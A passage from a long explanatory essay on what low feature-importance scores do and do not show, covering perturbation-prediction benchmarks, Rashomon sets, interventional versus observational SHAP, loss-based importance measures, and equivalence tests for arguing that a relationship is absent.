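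Viñas Torné and colleagues compared three models with a similar baseline on ten datasets. They scored each prediction by correlating the predicted change from undisturbed cells with the measured change. For single genes absent from training, the baseline beat all three models on every dataset. The models scored higher on datasets where different genes had more similar effects, and the correlation between this similarity and the model's score was 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT. When the researchers instead measured changes from the average disturbed cell, which largely removes the shared response, every method scored low, with scGPT marginally ahead.

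The loss explains part of this. As *Needles in the Haystack* observes, when biologists disturb one gene, only a tiny fraction of genes change meaningfully, so an average prediction is right for the vast majority of genes and wrong for those that matter. Those errors barely change a loss averaged over thousands of genes. *Diversity by Design* (2025) reports that models improved when the training loss gave genes biologically informed weights.

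*The Delta Gap* (Gao, 2026) shows how misleading a score over all genes can be. On 509 disturbed genes that GEARS had not seen, its predictions had a correlation of 0.977 with the measured activity, mostly because genes that are active in undisturbed cells are usually active in disturbed ones too. The predicted changes in activity had a correlation of only 0.076 with the measured changes, whereas predicting the same average change every time reached 0.267. When Gao added a term to the loss that rewards predicting the change, GEARS's correlation rose from 0.076 to 0.179.

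So GEARS was able to learn something that the original loss barely rewarded. But this doesn't show that the network learned more about individual genes, because it could have reached 0.179 by learning the shared response. Gao's paper also warrants some caution, because it describes the cells in its second dataset as lung cancer cells, while Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identify them as K562, a leukaemia line.

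Noise makes it even less rewarding to learn about individual genes. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AmbiModBench*, used separate groups of cells to measure the response to each of 490 disturbed genes more than once. They mixed one measurement with the average response over all the genes, and checked which mixture came closest to another measurement of the same gene. The squared error was lowest with 20% of the measurement and 80% of the average. In the simplest version of their calculation, the best weight for the measurement is

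$$a^{*}=\frac{s^2}{s^2+V}$$

where s² is the squared size of the response specific to that gene and V is the noise in the measurement. A weight of 0.2 would mean four times as much noise as signal. Squared error therefore favours predictions close to the average even when the alternative is a real measurement of the right gene. The correlation with the other measurement, by contrast, kept rising as the researchers increased the measurement's share.

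Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of having too few cases, using another type of cell. They trained kernel ridge regression, a fairly simple method, to predict the response from a numerical description of the disturbed gene's protein. For the 100 genes that responded most strongly, they counted how often the model correctly predicted whether activity rose or fell. The table shows the model's advantage over always predicting the average response.

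| Share of the 871 training genes | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over the average (percentage points) | 0.01 | 1.33 | 1.72 | 2.08 | 2.38 |

With about 87 training genes, an analyst would have found the identity of the disturbed gene useless for prediction. With the same method and test genes but about 218 training genes, it helped. Even with all the data, the gain is only two or three more correct answers per hundred, and the same method had no detectable advantage on the 490 genes mentioned above. Huang and colleagues argue that the number of training genes matters less than how closely they resemble the test genes. This experiment can't separate the two, because adding training genes also tends to give each test gene a closer match.

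The input does contain information that some models can use. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues consistently beat every other approach with a linear model that had learned representations of the disturbed genes from a separate perturbation experiment. Viñas Torné and colleagues found that scGPT could partly tell which genes destabilise the chromosomes when disturbed. Its AUROC was 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5, and no other method was substantially better than guessing.

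Researchers still dispute how much the deep models learn about individual genes. Miller, Mejia and colleagues (2025) blame the earlier results on poor metrics, and report in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines* that deep models beat the average on 14 datasets when scored with metrics that reliably separate good predictions from bad ones. But *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which GEARS, scGPT and a third model were close to chance at identifying which gene biologists had disturbed in a cell line absent from training. A review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, concludes that "the jury is still out".

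Some of the scores in this dispute are also too high for a purely statistical reason. *Spurious correlation inflates performance in single-cell perturbation prediction* points out that researchers usually subtract the average of the same undisturbed cells from both the prediction and the measurement. Any chance error in that average then affects both of the resulting changes and makes them look more alike.

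### Two features with the same information

The genomics models had no other input that could identify the gene the biologists had disturbed. In a table of patient records, however, several columns often contain much the same information, so a model can ignore one of them without losing any accuracy.

Blood pressure is usually similar in both arms. Suppose a clinic records both readings, they are always identical, and the outcome rises by one unit for each unit of pressure. Then the model

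$$f = w\,x_{\text{left}}+(1-w)\,x_{\text{right}}$$

makes the same predictions whatever the value of w. With w = 1 it ignores the right arm, with w = 0 it ignores the left, and with w = ½ it uses both equally. More records of the same kind can't show which version is correct, because they all fit equally well.

When features are identical or nearly so, the training method determines how much weight each one gets. Ridge regression, which penalises squared slopes, splits the weight evenly between identical features. The lasso tends to keep one of two nearly identical features and drop the other. In one simulation by Raskutti and colleagues, the outcome depended on the averages of three pairs of nearly identical features. The lasso gave the second feature of each pair a coefficient of zero, even though the outcome depended on both. Refitting the model without one feature at a time made all six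 look unimportant, because the other feature in the pair carried nearly the same information.

### The range across all good models

A score of zero from one model could therefore be an accident of training. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici address this by calculating how much any good model could rely on the feature. They start with a class of models, such as all linear models, and a reference model that predicts well. The analyst then sets a tolerance ε and keeps every model in the class whose loss is at most ε above the reference model's. Statisticians call this collection the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

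The analyst then measures each model's reliance on the feature as its permutation importance, the rise in loss when the feature's values are shuffled. The smallest and largest reliance in the set form a range called model class reliance. If the lower end is high, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, and if the upper end is near zero, none of them relies on it much.

The two arms show how wide the range can be. Suppose that both readings have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and that the outcome is the right-arm reading plus noise with a variance of 1. The best model gives the right arm a weight of 1 and ignores the left. A model with weights a for the left arm and b for the right has an extra squared error of

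$$a^2+(1-b)^2-2\rho\,a(1-b)$$

and shuffling its left-arm readings raises the squared error by 2ρa(1 − b). Within a tolerance of ε, the largest possible reliance on the left arm is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon}{1-\rho}$$

which occurs when a = 1 − b. With a tolerance of 0.01, or 1% of the best model's error, it takes the following values.

| Correlation between the arms | Largest reliance on the left arm |
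|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 |

For comparison, the best model's reliance on the right arm is 2. At a correlation of 0.99, one good model ignores the left arm and another gives it about 70% of the weight. If the tolerance rises to 0.02, the set also includes a model that uses only the left arm and so ignores the right-arm reading, the one that determines the outcome.

Finding the two ends of the range is harder for more complex models. Fisher and his co-authors give procedures for linear models and for kernel methods. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a program, TreeFARMS, that lists every good decision tree with few branches. The analyst can then calculate a feature's importance in each tree and find the minimum and maximum. If there are too many trees to list, the analyst can work from a sample.

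Separate ranges for each feature can mislead too. If the two arms' readings are nearly identical and the tolerance is large enough, the range for each arm starts at about zero, so a clinic might conclude it can stop measuring both. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) avoids this by recording each good model's reliance on all the features together. The cloud for the two arms would show that a good model can ignore either reading but not both.

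*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) objects that a range gives only the possible values of a feature's importance, not an estimate of it. It also reports that existing importance measures computed over sets of good models are unstable. Still, the upper end of the range is the most useful number for someone who wants to dismiss a feature, and a low upper end is much stronger evidence than a zero from one model.

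The range still applies only to the chosen class of models. In the two-coin example, replacing one coin with a random flip doesn't change the average squared error of any linear model. The range for each coin therefore contains only zero at every tolerance, even though the two coins together determine the outcome.

### Causes hidden behind an intermediate step

An input can also be redundant because the model has a later link in the same causal chain. Suppose each extra gram of salt a day raises blood pressure by 2 units, each unit of blood pressure raises the risk of a stroke by 0.1 percentage points, and salt affects stroke risk only through blood pressure. A model given both measurements will use blood pressure and ignore salt, because salt adds nothing once blood pressure is known. But a patient who eats 5 grams less salt a day will lower her blood pressure by 10 units and her risk by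 1 percentage point. If the model is retrained without blood pressure, salt gets a slope of 0.2 percentage points per gram.

*Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning* (Vowels, 2022) shows how completely an intermediate step can hide a cause. Vowels simulated 10,000 cases with eight inputs. One input, X, influences an intermediate variable, D, which influences the outcome. Raising X by 1 raises the outcome by 2 on average, and X and the outcome have a correlation of 0.92. The outcome causes another input, H, as a disease causes a symptom.

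Vowels then trained a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network on all eight inputs. He scored the inputs by their coefficients in the regression and with SHAP in the other two models. X looked unimportant in all three. In the random forest, H received almost all the importance because it is nearly a copy of the outcome. X still looked unimportant after he removed H, because D remained. X became important in the linear regression and the neural network only after he removed D as well. The random forest's scores remained hard to predict, even for someone who knew how the data were generated.

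In medical records, a prescription that doctors write only after making a diagnosis predicts the diagnosis almost perfectly, so a model given the prescription as an input may ignore every cause of the disease. An epidemiologist looking for risk factors would have to remove columns like this before training.

Removing intermediate steps isn't always right, because it changes the question. A model without blood pressure shows whether salt is associated with strokes by any route, while a model with it shows whether salt adds anything beyond its effect on blood pressure. Raskutti and colleagues discuss the same choice in gene experiments, where disturbing one gene may change another only through a third. They suggest that someone choosing a drug target should arguably look only for direct effects. That seems debatable, since a drug that acts through an intermediate gene may still have the effect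 the patient needs.

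## What do explanations of a model say about the data?

Suppose the clinic's model uses the blood pressure reading from the right arm but not the left. The left arm could reasonably get a score of zero, because the model doesn't use it, or a score nearly as high as the right arm's, because the two readings carry nearly the same information. Chen and colleagues call this a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. They recommend interventional SHAP to people who want to know about the model, and observational SHAP to people who mainly care about the process behind the data.

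### Two scores for an unused reading

Let both readings follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, measured in standard deviations from the average, and let the model return the right-arm reading. As with waist circumference and BMI, interventional SHAP gives the unused reading 0 and the other one all the credit, while observational SHAP divides the credit between them:

$$\phi_{\text{left}}=\frac{\rho\,x_{\text{left}}}{2}\qquad\qquad \phi_{\text{right}}=x_{\text{right}}-\frac{\rho\,x_{\text{left}}}{2}$$

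The table gives the scores for two patients at a correlation of 0.9.

| Left reading | Right reading | Interventional: left | Interventional: right | Observational: left | Observational: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

The patient in the bottom row is unusual, since only about 2% of people with a left-arm reading of 2 have a right-arm reading of 0.9 or lower. But for this patient, observational SHAP gives all the credit to the reading the model ignores and none to the one it returns. A model can therefore use a feature with an observational score of zero and ignore one with a large score.

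### The case for interventional SHAP

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that interventional SHAP is the right version in principle, not just an easily computed approximation to the observational one. They distinguish a patient's actual blood pressure from the number entered into the program. An explanation of the program should describe how its output would change if someone entered a different number. Entering a new number for the left arm doesn't change the number for the right arm, so the omitted inputs should keep their usual distribution whatever values the known inputs take. They assume only that the program's inputs determine its output, so they don't need a theory of how the real quantities influence each other.

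The simplest example from Janzing and his co-authors has two binary inputs, which are always equal and are 1 half of the time, and a model that returns one of them. Observational SHAP gives the input the model ignores ¼ when both are 1 and −¼ when both are 0, half of the total credit in either case. They conclude that researchers were wrong to try to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distributions more accurately.

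Chen and colleagues compared interventional and observational SHAP on loan applications. They trained a logistic regression to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and replaced up to ten of them with their average values, starting with the highest ranked. The predicted log odds of default fell much further when the ranking came from interventional SHAP. This was almost guaranteed, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features. Setting one feature to its average changes them by exactly the size of its interventional score, so no other ranking could have produced a larger drop. Still, the experiment illustrates how choosing the wrong version can mislead people in practice. An applicant who followed the observational scores might work hard to improve something that the bank's model doesn't use.

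### The case for observational SHAP

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) objects that interventional SHAP evaluates models on inputs that never occur, where their behaviour is unpredictable. It demonstrates this with 10,000 artificial data points, each with 20 features. In 99% of them, all the features are noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the rest, five features are readings of the opposite value, which makes these points outliers. A standard outlier detector classified every point correctly.

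The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features got the five largest scores. By this measure, interventional SHAP was wrong for a quarter of the outliers when there was hardly any noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Observational SHAP was wrong far less often. Interventional SHAP fills in omitted features from other rows, which often combines readings near 0 with readings near 1 and so creates artificial outliers. The scores accurately average the detector's responses to these mixtures, which is not what the user wanted to know.

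In their other main example, they trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then continued training it with a penalty for depending on a sensitive feature, sex. The altered network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional score for sex averaged zero over the data, while its observational scores were similar to the original network's.

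Both versions are partly right here. The interventional score reflects that the altered network apparently makes little use of the sex column. But other columns can stand in for sex, and with 98.5% of the predictions unchanged, any gap between women and men is very unlikely to have closed. An auditor would be wrong to conclude from the zero score that the network treats women and men alike.

Raskutti and colleagues describe several definitions of fairness as claims that a protected attribute is irrelevant in a particular sense. Demographic parity requires the predictions to be independent of the attribute. Equalised odds requires this independence within each group of people who have the same true outcome. Counterfactual fairness requires the predictions to stay the same if the attribute were changed, along with everything it influences. Even a proof that a model ignores the sex column would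 not show that the model meets any of these definitions.

### When observational scores describe the data

Observational SHAP connects directly to the data if the model is perfect. Frye and colleagues show that when a model's predicted probabilities equal the true ones, the value of a set S of known features becomes

$$v^{\mathrm{obs}}(S)=p(y\mid x_S)$$

This is the probability of the outcome given those features alone, and it no longer depends on the model. The researchers checked the connection on survey data in which ten yes/no answers about other drugs predict whether a person has taken LSD. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the answers and calculated how much accuracy each answer added on average. These averages agreed with the observational scores of a single forest trained on all ten answers.

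When a model misses a pattern in the data, as the best linear model does with the two coins, its attribution scores don't reflect that pattern. Observational SHAP passes credit from features the model uses to other features that correlate with them, but it can't give credit for a pattern the model never learned.

Giving credit to correlated features, as observational SHAP does, helps when a model has dropped one of several similar features. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of their activity plus noise. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP value, using both observational and interventional SHAP. Down to every position, the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. When the lasso keeps only one gene from a correlated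 group, the others get an interventional score of zero, whether or not they are among the 40.

Changing the model worked about as well as changing the attribution method. The researchers fitted an elastic net, which combines the penalties of the lasso and ridge regression and so tends to spread weight over correlated genes. Interventional SHAP then recovered more of the 40 genes than it had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours. Neither approach can distinguish a gene that drives the response from one whose activity closely follows that gene's, so a biologist would still have to test the top genes in the laboratory.

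### What a loss of accuracy implies

Unlike SHAP, scores that measure accuracy use the recorded outcomes, so they are more directly connected to the data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) works out what such scores imply. Three of the scores measure how much the model's average loss changes when a feature's values are replaced. They differ in how the replacement values are chosen.

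- *Permutation importance* shuffles the column, which breaks the feature's relationship with the outcome and with every other feature.
- *Conditional importance* draws the new value from the feature's distribution given all the other features, so its relationships with them survive.
- *Relative importance* draws it from the distribution given a chosen group of features. A doctor could use it to find out whether a few cheap blood tests can replace an expensive one.

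Permutation importance and conditional importance can differ for the same feature. Suppose half of patients are infected, a laboratory test is always right, and a home test is right 90% of the time. A model that predicts infection from the home test alone has an error rate of 10%. Shuffling the home results across patients raises the error rate to 50%, so the home test's permutation importance is 0.4. Redrawing each home result from patients with the same laboratory result gives results that are right as often as the old ones. The error rate stays at 10%, so the home test's conditional importance is zero.

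| | Permutation importance | Conditional importance | Marginally associated with infection? | Conditionally associated with infection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Home test** | 0.4 | 0 | Yes | No |
| **Laboratory test** | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Both tests have a conditional importance of zero. This score agrees with the data for the home test, since a home result adds nothing to a laboratory result. But it is badly wrong for the laboratory test, because the model does not use the only conclusive test.

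The next table lists the results that Ewald and colleagues collect or prove. Cross-entropy is a loss that penalises a model for giving a low probability to what happened. A model optimal for cross-entropy predicts the true distribution of the outcome given the features. The last row covers the drop in accuracy when the analyst retrains the model without the feature.

| Score | A non-zero score implies | A score of zero implies |
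|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Marginal association, if the feature is independent of the other features among cases with the same outcome | No marginal association, if the model is optimal for cross-entropy and the feature is independent of the others both overall and among cases with the same outcome |
| Conditional importance | Conditional association, for any model | No conditional association, if the model is optimal for cross-entropy |
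| Importance relative to a group G | Association given G, if the feature is independent of the features outside G among cases with the same outcome and the same values of G | No association given G, if the model is optimal for cross-entropy and the feature is independent of the features outside G among cases with the same values of G, whether or not the outcome is also the same |
| Retraining without the feature | Conditional association, if both models are optimal for squared error or for cross-entropy | No conditional association, if both models are optimal for cross-entropy |

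Throughout the table, interpreting a zero score requires stronger conditions than interpreting a non-zero one, and conditional importance shows why. Suppose a feature adds no information about the outcome once the other features are known. Redrawing its values given the other features then leaves the joint distribution of the data unchanged, so the average loss of any model, however bad, stays the same. If even one model's average loss changes, the feature must add information about the outcome.

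No such argument applies to a zero, because the loss also stays the same when the model ignores the feature. A zero is informative only if the model could not have been so accurate without using all the information in the features about the outcome. Optimality for cross-entropy guarantees this, but optimality for squared error doesn't, as the example of the bus in rush hour showed.

The proof about non-zero scores assumes that the new values come from the true conditional distribution, which an analyst has to estimate. The condition on zero scores is harder to meet because it requires an optimal model, and Ewald and colleagues consider it virtually impossible in practice to construct a model that is certainly optimal.

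### False alarms and overlooked associations

Permutation importance can be non-zero even for pure noise. In one of Ewald and colleagues' proofs, two columns contain identical noise, unrelated to the outcome, and the model returns the difference between them, which is always zero. The model's average squared error is 1. Shuffling one column makes the columns differ and raises the error to 3, so the shuffled column gets an importance of 2.

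Much the same thing happened in a model they trained. They simulated 10,000 cases with five features, two of which were near-identical columns of noise, and fitted a linear model with interactions to 70% of the cases. The fitted model gave the two columns weights of 0.36 and −0.36. Their effects cancelled out on the original data but not after shuffling, so permutation importance wrongly marked both columns as relevant.

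Such false alarms can occur even when features are independent. Each coin has a high permutation importance in a model that predicts the two-coin outcome perfectly, although neither coin has a marginal association with the outcome.

In the same simulation, x₄ and x₅ both have a conditional association with the outcome. The outcome is x₄ + x₅ + x₄x₅ plus noise, and x₄ is a slightly noisy copy of x₃, so the small difference between x₄ and x₃ affects the outcome. Ewald and colleagues, however, describe x₅ as the only feature with a conditional association, and report that conditional importance and retraining correctly identified it.

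The linear model's test error of about 0.01 suggests that the noise terms have a standard deviation of 0.1. If so, retraining without x₄ would raise the lowest achievable squared error from 0.01 to 0.03, and retraining without x₅ would raise it to about 2. On a chart scaled to the largest score, the bar for x₄ would be about 1% as tall as the bar for x₅ and would look like zero, even though removing x₄ would triple the lowest achievable squared error.

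### When the senses of irrelevance agree

Raskutti and colleagues derive similar conditions without starting from any particular score. They prove when two of their five definitions of irrelevance must agree.

Functional and conditional irrelevance agree when the outcome is an exact function of the features and the model is that function. The function must also be continuous in the feature being assessed, and that feature must still be able to vary over a continuous range once the others are known. The last condition excludes redundant features, such as two identical columns. Each column is conditionally irrelevant, but a model that averages them uses both.

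Risk-based and conditional irrelevance agree when the loss captures the whole distribution of outcomes and the class of models is rich enough. A class is rich enough if it contains the true distribution given all the features, and can still express that distribution without the feature whenever the feature adds nothing. Weighted sums were not rich enough in the example of the square plots.

Marginal and causal irrelevance agree when a feature's value is assigned at random, provided that each person's recorded outcome is the one the assigned value produces and every value in question had some chance of being assigned.

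The last of these results says that if a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. Marginal irrelevance does not imply conditional irrelevance even then, as the example of the two coins shows.

Together, these results let us argue from a model to a causal claim. Suppose a trial assigns a drug at random, and a model predicts recovery from the drug and from measurements taken before treatment. If the model is optimal for cross-entropy and its predictions don't depend on the drug, then the drug is conditionally irrelevant. Randomisation makes the drug independent of the earlier measurements, so it is also marginally irrelevant and therefore doesn't change the chance of recovery in the population as a whole.

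If the data also include a blood pressure reading taken a week after treatment, the drug may influence that reading. The drug would then not be independent of the other features, so conditional irrelevance would no longer imply marginal irrelevance. An optimal model could ignore the drug even if it cures people by lowering their blood pressure.

### Ten mechanisms and several answer keys

Raskutti and colleagues' simulation shows how much the results depend on the sense of irrelevance used. Each of its ten mechanisms has 18 features, six with a designed role and twelve that are independent noise. The researchers generated seven datasets for each mechanism at each sample size of 50, 500 and 5,000. For methods that explain a fixed model, they generally supplied the true function behind the outcomes, so that a badly trained model could not distort the scores. They then used the same scores to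 calculate, for each sense of irrelevance, what share of its total importance each method gave to irrelevant features.

In one mechanism, three features influence the outcome and three others are close copies of them. Correlation with the outcome gave the copies high importance, which is right only as a measure of marginal association. Knockoffs, a method that compares each feature with an artificial counterpart, gave the copies almost no importance, but it needed a larger sample to distinguish them reliably from the features that influence the outcome.

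In another mechanism, variables form chains that lead to the outcome. SAGE, which computes Shapley values of predictive accuracy, rated the early variables as important because they improve predictions whenever the later ones are missing from the subset. MinSHAP, which uses each variable's smallest contribution across subsets, gave them no importance. The SAGE scores would suit a doctor looking for an early point to intervene, and the MinSHAP scores would suit a clinic that wants to avoid unnecessary measurements.

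The mechanism that uses the averages of three pairs of nearly identical features is harder to judge. In each pair, one feature is a noisy copy of the other. Integrated Gradients gave both features high importance, and about half of it went to the copies because the function weights the two equally. None of this importance is misplaced if an irrelevant feature is one the function doesn't use, but the copies' half is misplaced according to the conditional answer key.

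However, that answer key is only approximately right. The noise in each copy affects the outcome through the average, so each copy carries a little information of its own, which a large enough sample would reveal. The researchers also label the copies causally irrelevant, which looks like a mistake because each copy has a weight of 1.5 in their formula. Raising a copy by 1 while leaving the original alone would raise the average outcome by 1.5.

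Some disagreements between methods come from errors rather than from differences in what the methods measure. In two mechanisms, the features affect the outcome only in combination with a partner. MinSHAP aims to detect conditional relevance, which these features have, but it gave all of them zero because a feature contributes nothing to a subset that lacks its partner. The low scores from tree ensembles that never learned the interactions also miss this relevance.

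### Eleven opinions about a tumour

The breast cancer study, in which MinSHAP gave all 300 molecular features a score of zero, has no known correct scores to compare the results with. Raskutti and colleagues also applied eleven other methods to the same task, distinguishing 362 ductal tumours from 99 lobular ones. They scaled each method's scores to add up to 1 and used principal component analysis to find the main differences between the methods.

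The largest component accounted for 80.1% of the variation. It separated methods that spread importance over many features, such as correlation, from methods that concentrate it on a few. The next component accounted for 13.8%, and the researchers interpret it as a contrast between conditional and functional relevance. They illustrate it with three features:

- Beta-catenin, a protein, got high importance from Integrated Gradients, and the predicted probability changed steeply with it. Knockoffs did not detect any conditional association.
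- A microRNA labelled MIMAT0000267 got high importance from the lasso and from knockoffs, although its partial dependence curve was fairly flat.
- E-cadherin, another protein, got modest importance from both kinds of method.

A biologist who discarded features with low scores would therefore drop beta-catenin after using knockoffs, and might drop the microRNA after looking at partial dependence curves. Pathologists routinely stain for E-cadherin to tell lobular tumours from ductal ones, because lobular tumours usually lack it, yet its scores were unremarkable.

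The study is good evidence that the choice of method matters, but weaker evidence about why. The contrast between conditional and functional relevance accounts for only 13.8% of the variation, and the researchers based their interpretation of it on features they picked for their extreme positions. Scores may be spread over many features because many are related to the tumour type, but noise in retrained models can have the same effect. The methods also differed in the models they used. Some explained a random forest, some retrained a different kind of tree ensemble, and the lasso fitted its own linear model.

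### Evidence that links a model to the world

Doctors know that E-cadherin matters from looking at tumours, not from a classifier. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that to learn about the world from a model, people most need outside evidence like this, which shows whether the model and the phenomenon work alike. She calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", and thinks it limits what people can learn from a model much more than the model's complexity does.

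Her main illustration is a simple model by the economist Thomas Schelling. He placed two kinds of coins on a checkerboard and moved any coin if fewer than 30% of its neighbours were of its own kind. After enough moves, the board was segregated. The model explained how mild preferences could segregate a city, but did not show whether they had done so anywhere. Researchers tested that years later and found limited support. Until then, even someone who understood the model completely could not have used it to explain why any real city was segregated.

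This is also why the hospital needs separate evidence about living alone, even after proving that its readmission model ignores the entry.

*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) describes more precisely what could connect a model to the data by comparing two models of pupils' mathematics grades. The first is a line that predicts the grade from the pupil's Portuguese grade, and its slope of 0.77 describes how strongly the two grades are related. The second is a neural network that uses all the recorded attributes. Its squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the line, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about the pupils, and only the network as a whole represents how grades depend on the attributes.

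They therefore distinguish auditing a model from learning about a phenomenon. To learn about a phenomenon, they propose starting with a question about how the outcome depends on the features, checking that the question can be answered from the distribution of the data, estimating the answer from the trained model, and calculating the uncertainty. The estimate should rely on combinations of features that occur together in the data, as observational SHAP does. It describes associations, not causes, unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

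Adding statistics such as p-values to an audit of a model doesn't by itself make it an inference about the data. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a table of SHAP scores with confidence intervals and p-values. The p-values come from a regression on the model's predictions, and Kim and colleagues state that the table describes the trained model. A large p-value in the table is no evidence that a feature is unrelated to the recorded outcomes.

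Some researchers hope to interpret individual parts of a network, as we interpret the slope of a line, by finding the concept each part represents. Freiesleben and colleagues doubt that this will work for ordinary networks. They cite a unit in an image classifier that responds to cats' heads, car bodies and bees, and experiments in which altering a unit didn't affect predictions in the way its supposed concept would suggest.

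Philosophers also disagree about link uncertainty. In *Do ML models represent their targets?*, Sullivan treats machine learning models as highly idealised toy models, much like Schelling's checkerboard. In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) questions the comparison and regards machine learning models as phenomenological models, which capture regularities in observations without describing the mechanism behind them. This view has some merit, because a trained network, unlike the checkerboard, is connected to data from the start. If it predicts new cases well, the patterns it relies on must exist in those cases too.

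However, good predictions support conclusions drawn from high scores much better than those drawn from low ones. They are evidence that the features a model uses carry information, at least together. They are only weak evidence about the features it leaves out, since the clinic could train one model on the left arm and another on the right and get almost equally good predictions from both.

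## How can one argue that a relationship is absent?

To argue that a feature is unrelated to an outcome, an analyst has to state how strong a relationship must be to matter, and then show that the analysis would have detected one that strong. A low attribution score provides neither this threshold nor evidence that the analysis would have detected such a relationship.

### Finding nothing and finding something small

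An ordinary significance test starts from the hypothesis that an effect is zero and calculates a p-value, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if that hypothesis is true. A small p-value is evidence against the hypothesis. A large one may only mean that there were too few data, so it isn't evidence that the effect is zero. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, writes that many biologists forget this and treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect.

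Two trials could each find that a drug lowers blood pressure by 1 unit more than a placebo does, with a 95% confidence interval from −1 to 3 in one trial and from −19 to 21 in the other. Neither result is statistically significant, but only the narrower interval excludes a large effect, such as a difference of 10 units.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that an effect is negligible. The analyst chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is at least that large. In an example from *Making 'null effects' informative*, patients rate back pain on a 100 mm scale and start to report feeling "slightly better" at a difference of 9 mm. A test that rejects differences of 9 mm or more therefore shows that two treatments are equivalent for practical purposes, though no test can show that the difference is exactly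 zero.

The usual procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*, is to run two one-sided tests, one against effects above the margin and one against effects equally far below zero. At the 5% level, both succeed when the 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. For the more precise trial, that interval runs from about −0.7 to 2.7, so both tests succeed with a margin of 3 but not with a margin of 2. Lakens recommends setting the margin in advance. Otherwise, anyone can pick one slightly wider than the interval.

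Halsey also recommends Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the effect is exactly zero with how probable they are under a chosen spread of other effects. A Bayes factor can support an effect of zero over that spread, but choosing a different spread can change the result.

Narrow margins require a lot of data. Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, give an equivalence test for the share of the outcome's variance that a linear regression explains. With N cases, K features, an observed share R² and a margin Δ, the analyst calculates

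$$F=\frac{R^2/K}{(1-R^2)/(N-K-1)}\qquad\qquad \lambda=\frac{N\Delta}{1-\Delta}$$

The p-value is the probability that a noncentral F distribution with K and N − K − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality λ gives a value no larger than F. This is the chance of seeing a share this small or smaller if the true share were Δ. With a margin of 1% and a single feature that explains nothing, the test shows that the share is below the margin about 87% of the time with 1,000 cases, but only about 22% of the time with 300. With very large samples, a feature's share can be both significantly above zero and significantly below the margin, in which case its effect is real but negligible.

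### Retraining without the feature

For a machine learning model, the most direct check is to retrain it without the feature and compare the two models on new cases. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO. The retrained model can still use any information that the remaining features share with the missing one, so the comparison measures what the feature adds to them.

Suppose a hospital trains one readmission model with the entry for living alone and one without it, then tests both on 10,000 other patients. Only the model with the entry is right for 480 patients, and only the model without it is right for 460. The entry therefore improves accuracy by 20 in 10,000, or 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.008.

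The hospital can say that the entry adds at most about 0.008 to the accuracy of this kind of model, but not that living alone is unrelated to readmission, because marital status might carry the same information. If it had decided beforehand that gains below 0.01 don't matter, an equivalence test would support dropping the entry. With a margin of 0.005 instead of 0.01, the result would be inconclusive.

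As with the rare allergy, a gain of 0.008 could also come from a large improvement for a few patients.

The interval reflects only the luck of which patients were in the test set. Ewald and colleagues point out that such results apply to models trained on one particular dataset. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, aim for a broader claim and define importance without reference to any trained model:

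$$\psi_j = V(f_0)-V(f_{0,-j})$$

V is a measure of accuracy, f₀ is the best possible predictor that uses all the features, and f₀,₋ⱼ is the best possible predictor without feature j. Trained models are used only to estimate the accuracy of these two predictors.

Ordinary confidence intervals for this quantity fail when it is zero, the value of most interest here. If the feature adds nothing, the best predictors with and without it are the same function. The main chance errors in the two accuracy estimates then cancel, and the usual formula doesn't describe the errors that remain. Williamson and colleagues estimate the two accuracies on separate parts of the data so that the main errors can't cancel.

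Testing the two models on different patients makes the interval wider. If the hospital tests each model on a different 5,000 of the 10,000 patients, and each is right for 80% of them, the interval around a gain of 0.002 runs from about −0.014 to 0.018.

Williamson and colleagues also propose testing whether a feature's importance exceeds a threshold, since even a trivial importance becomes statistically significant with enough data. A significant result can support a claim that the feature matters, but after a nonsignificant result the importance may still be above the threshold. A claim of absence therefore requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the importance to be below the threshold.

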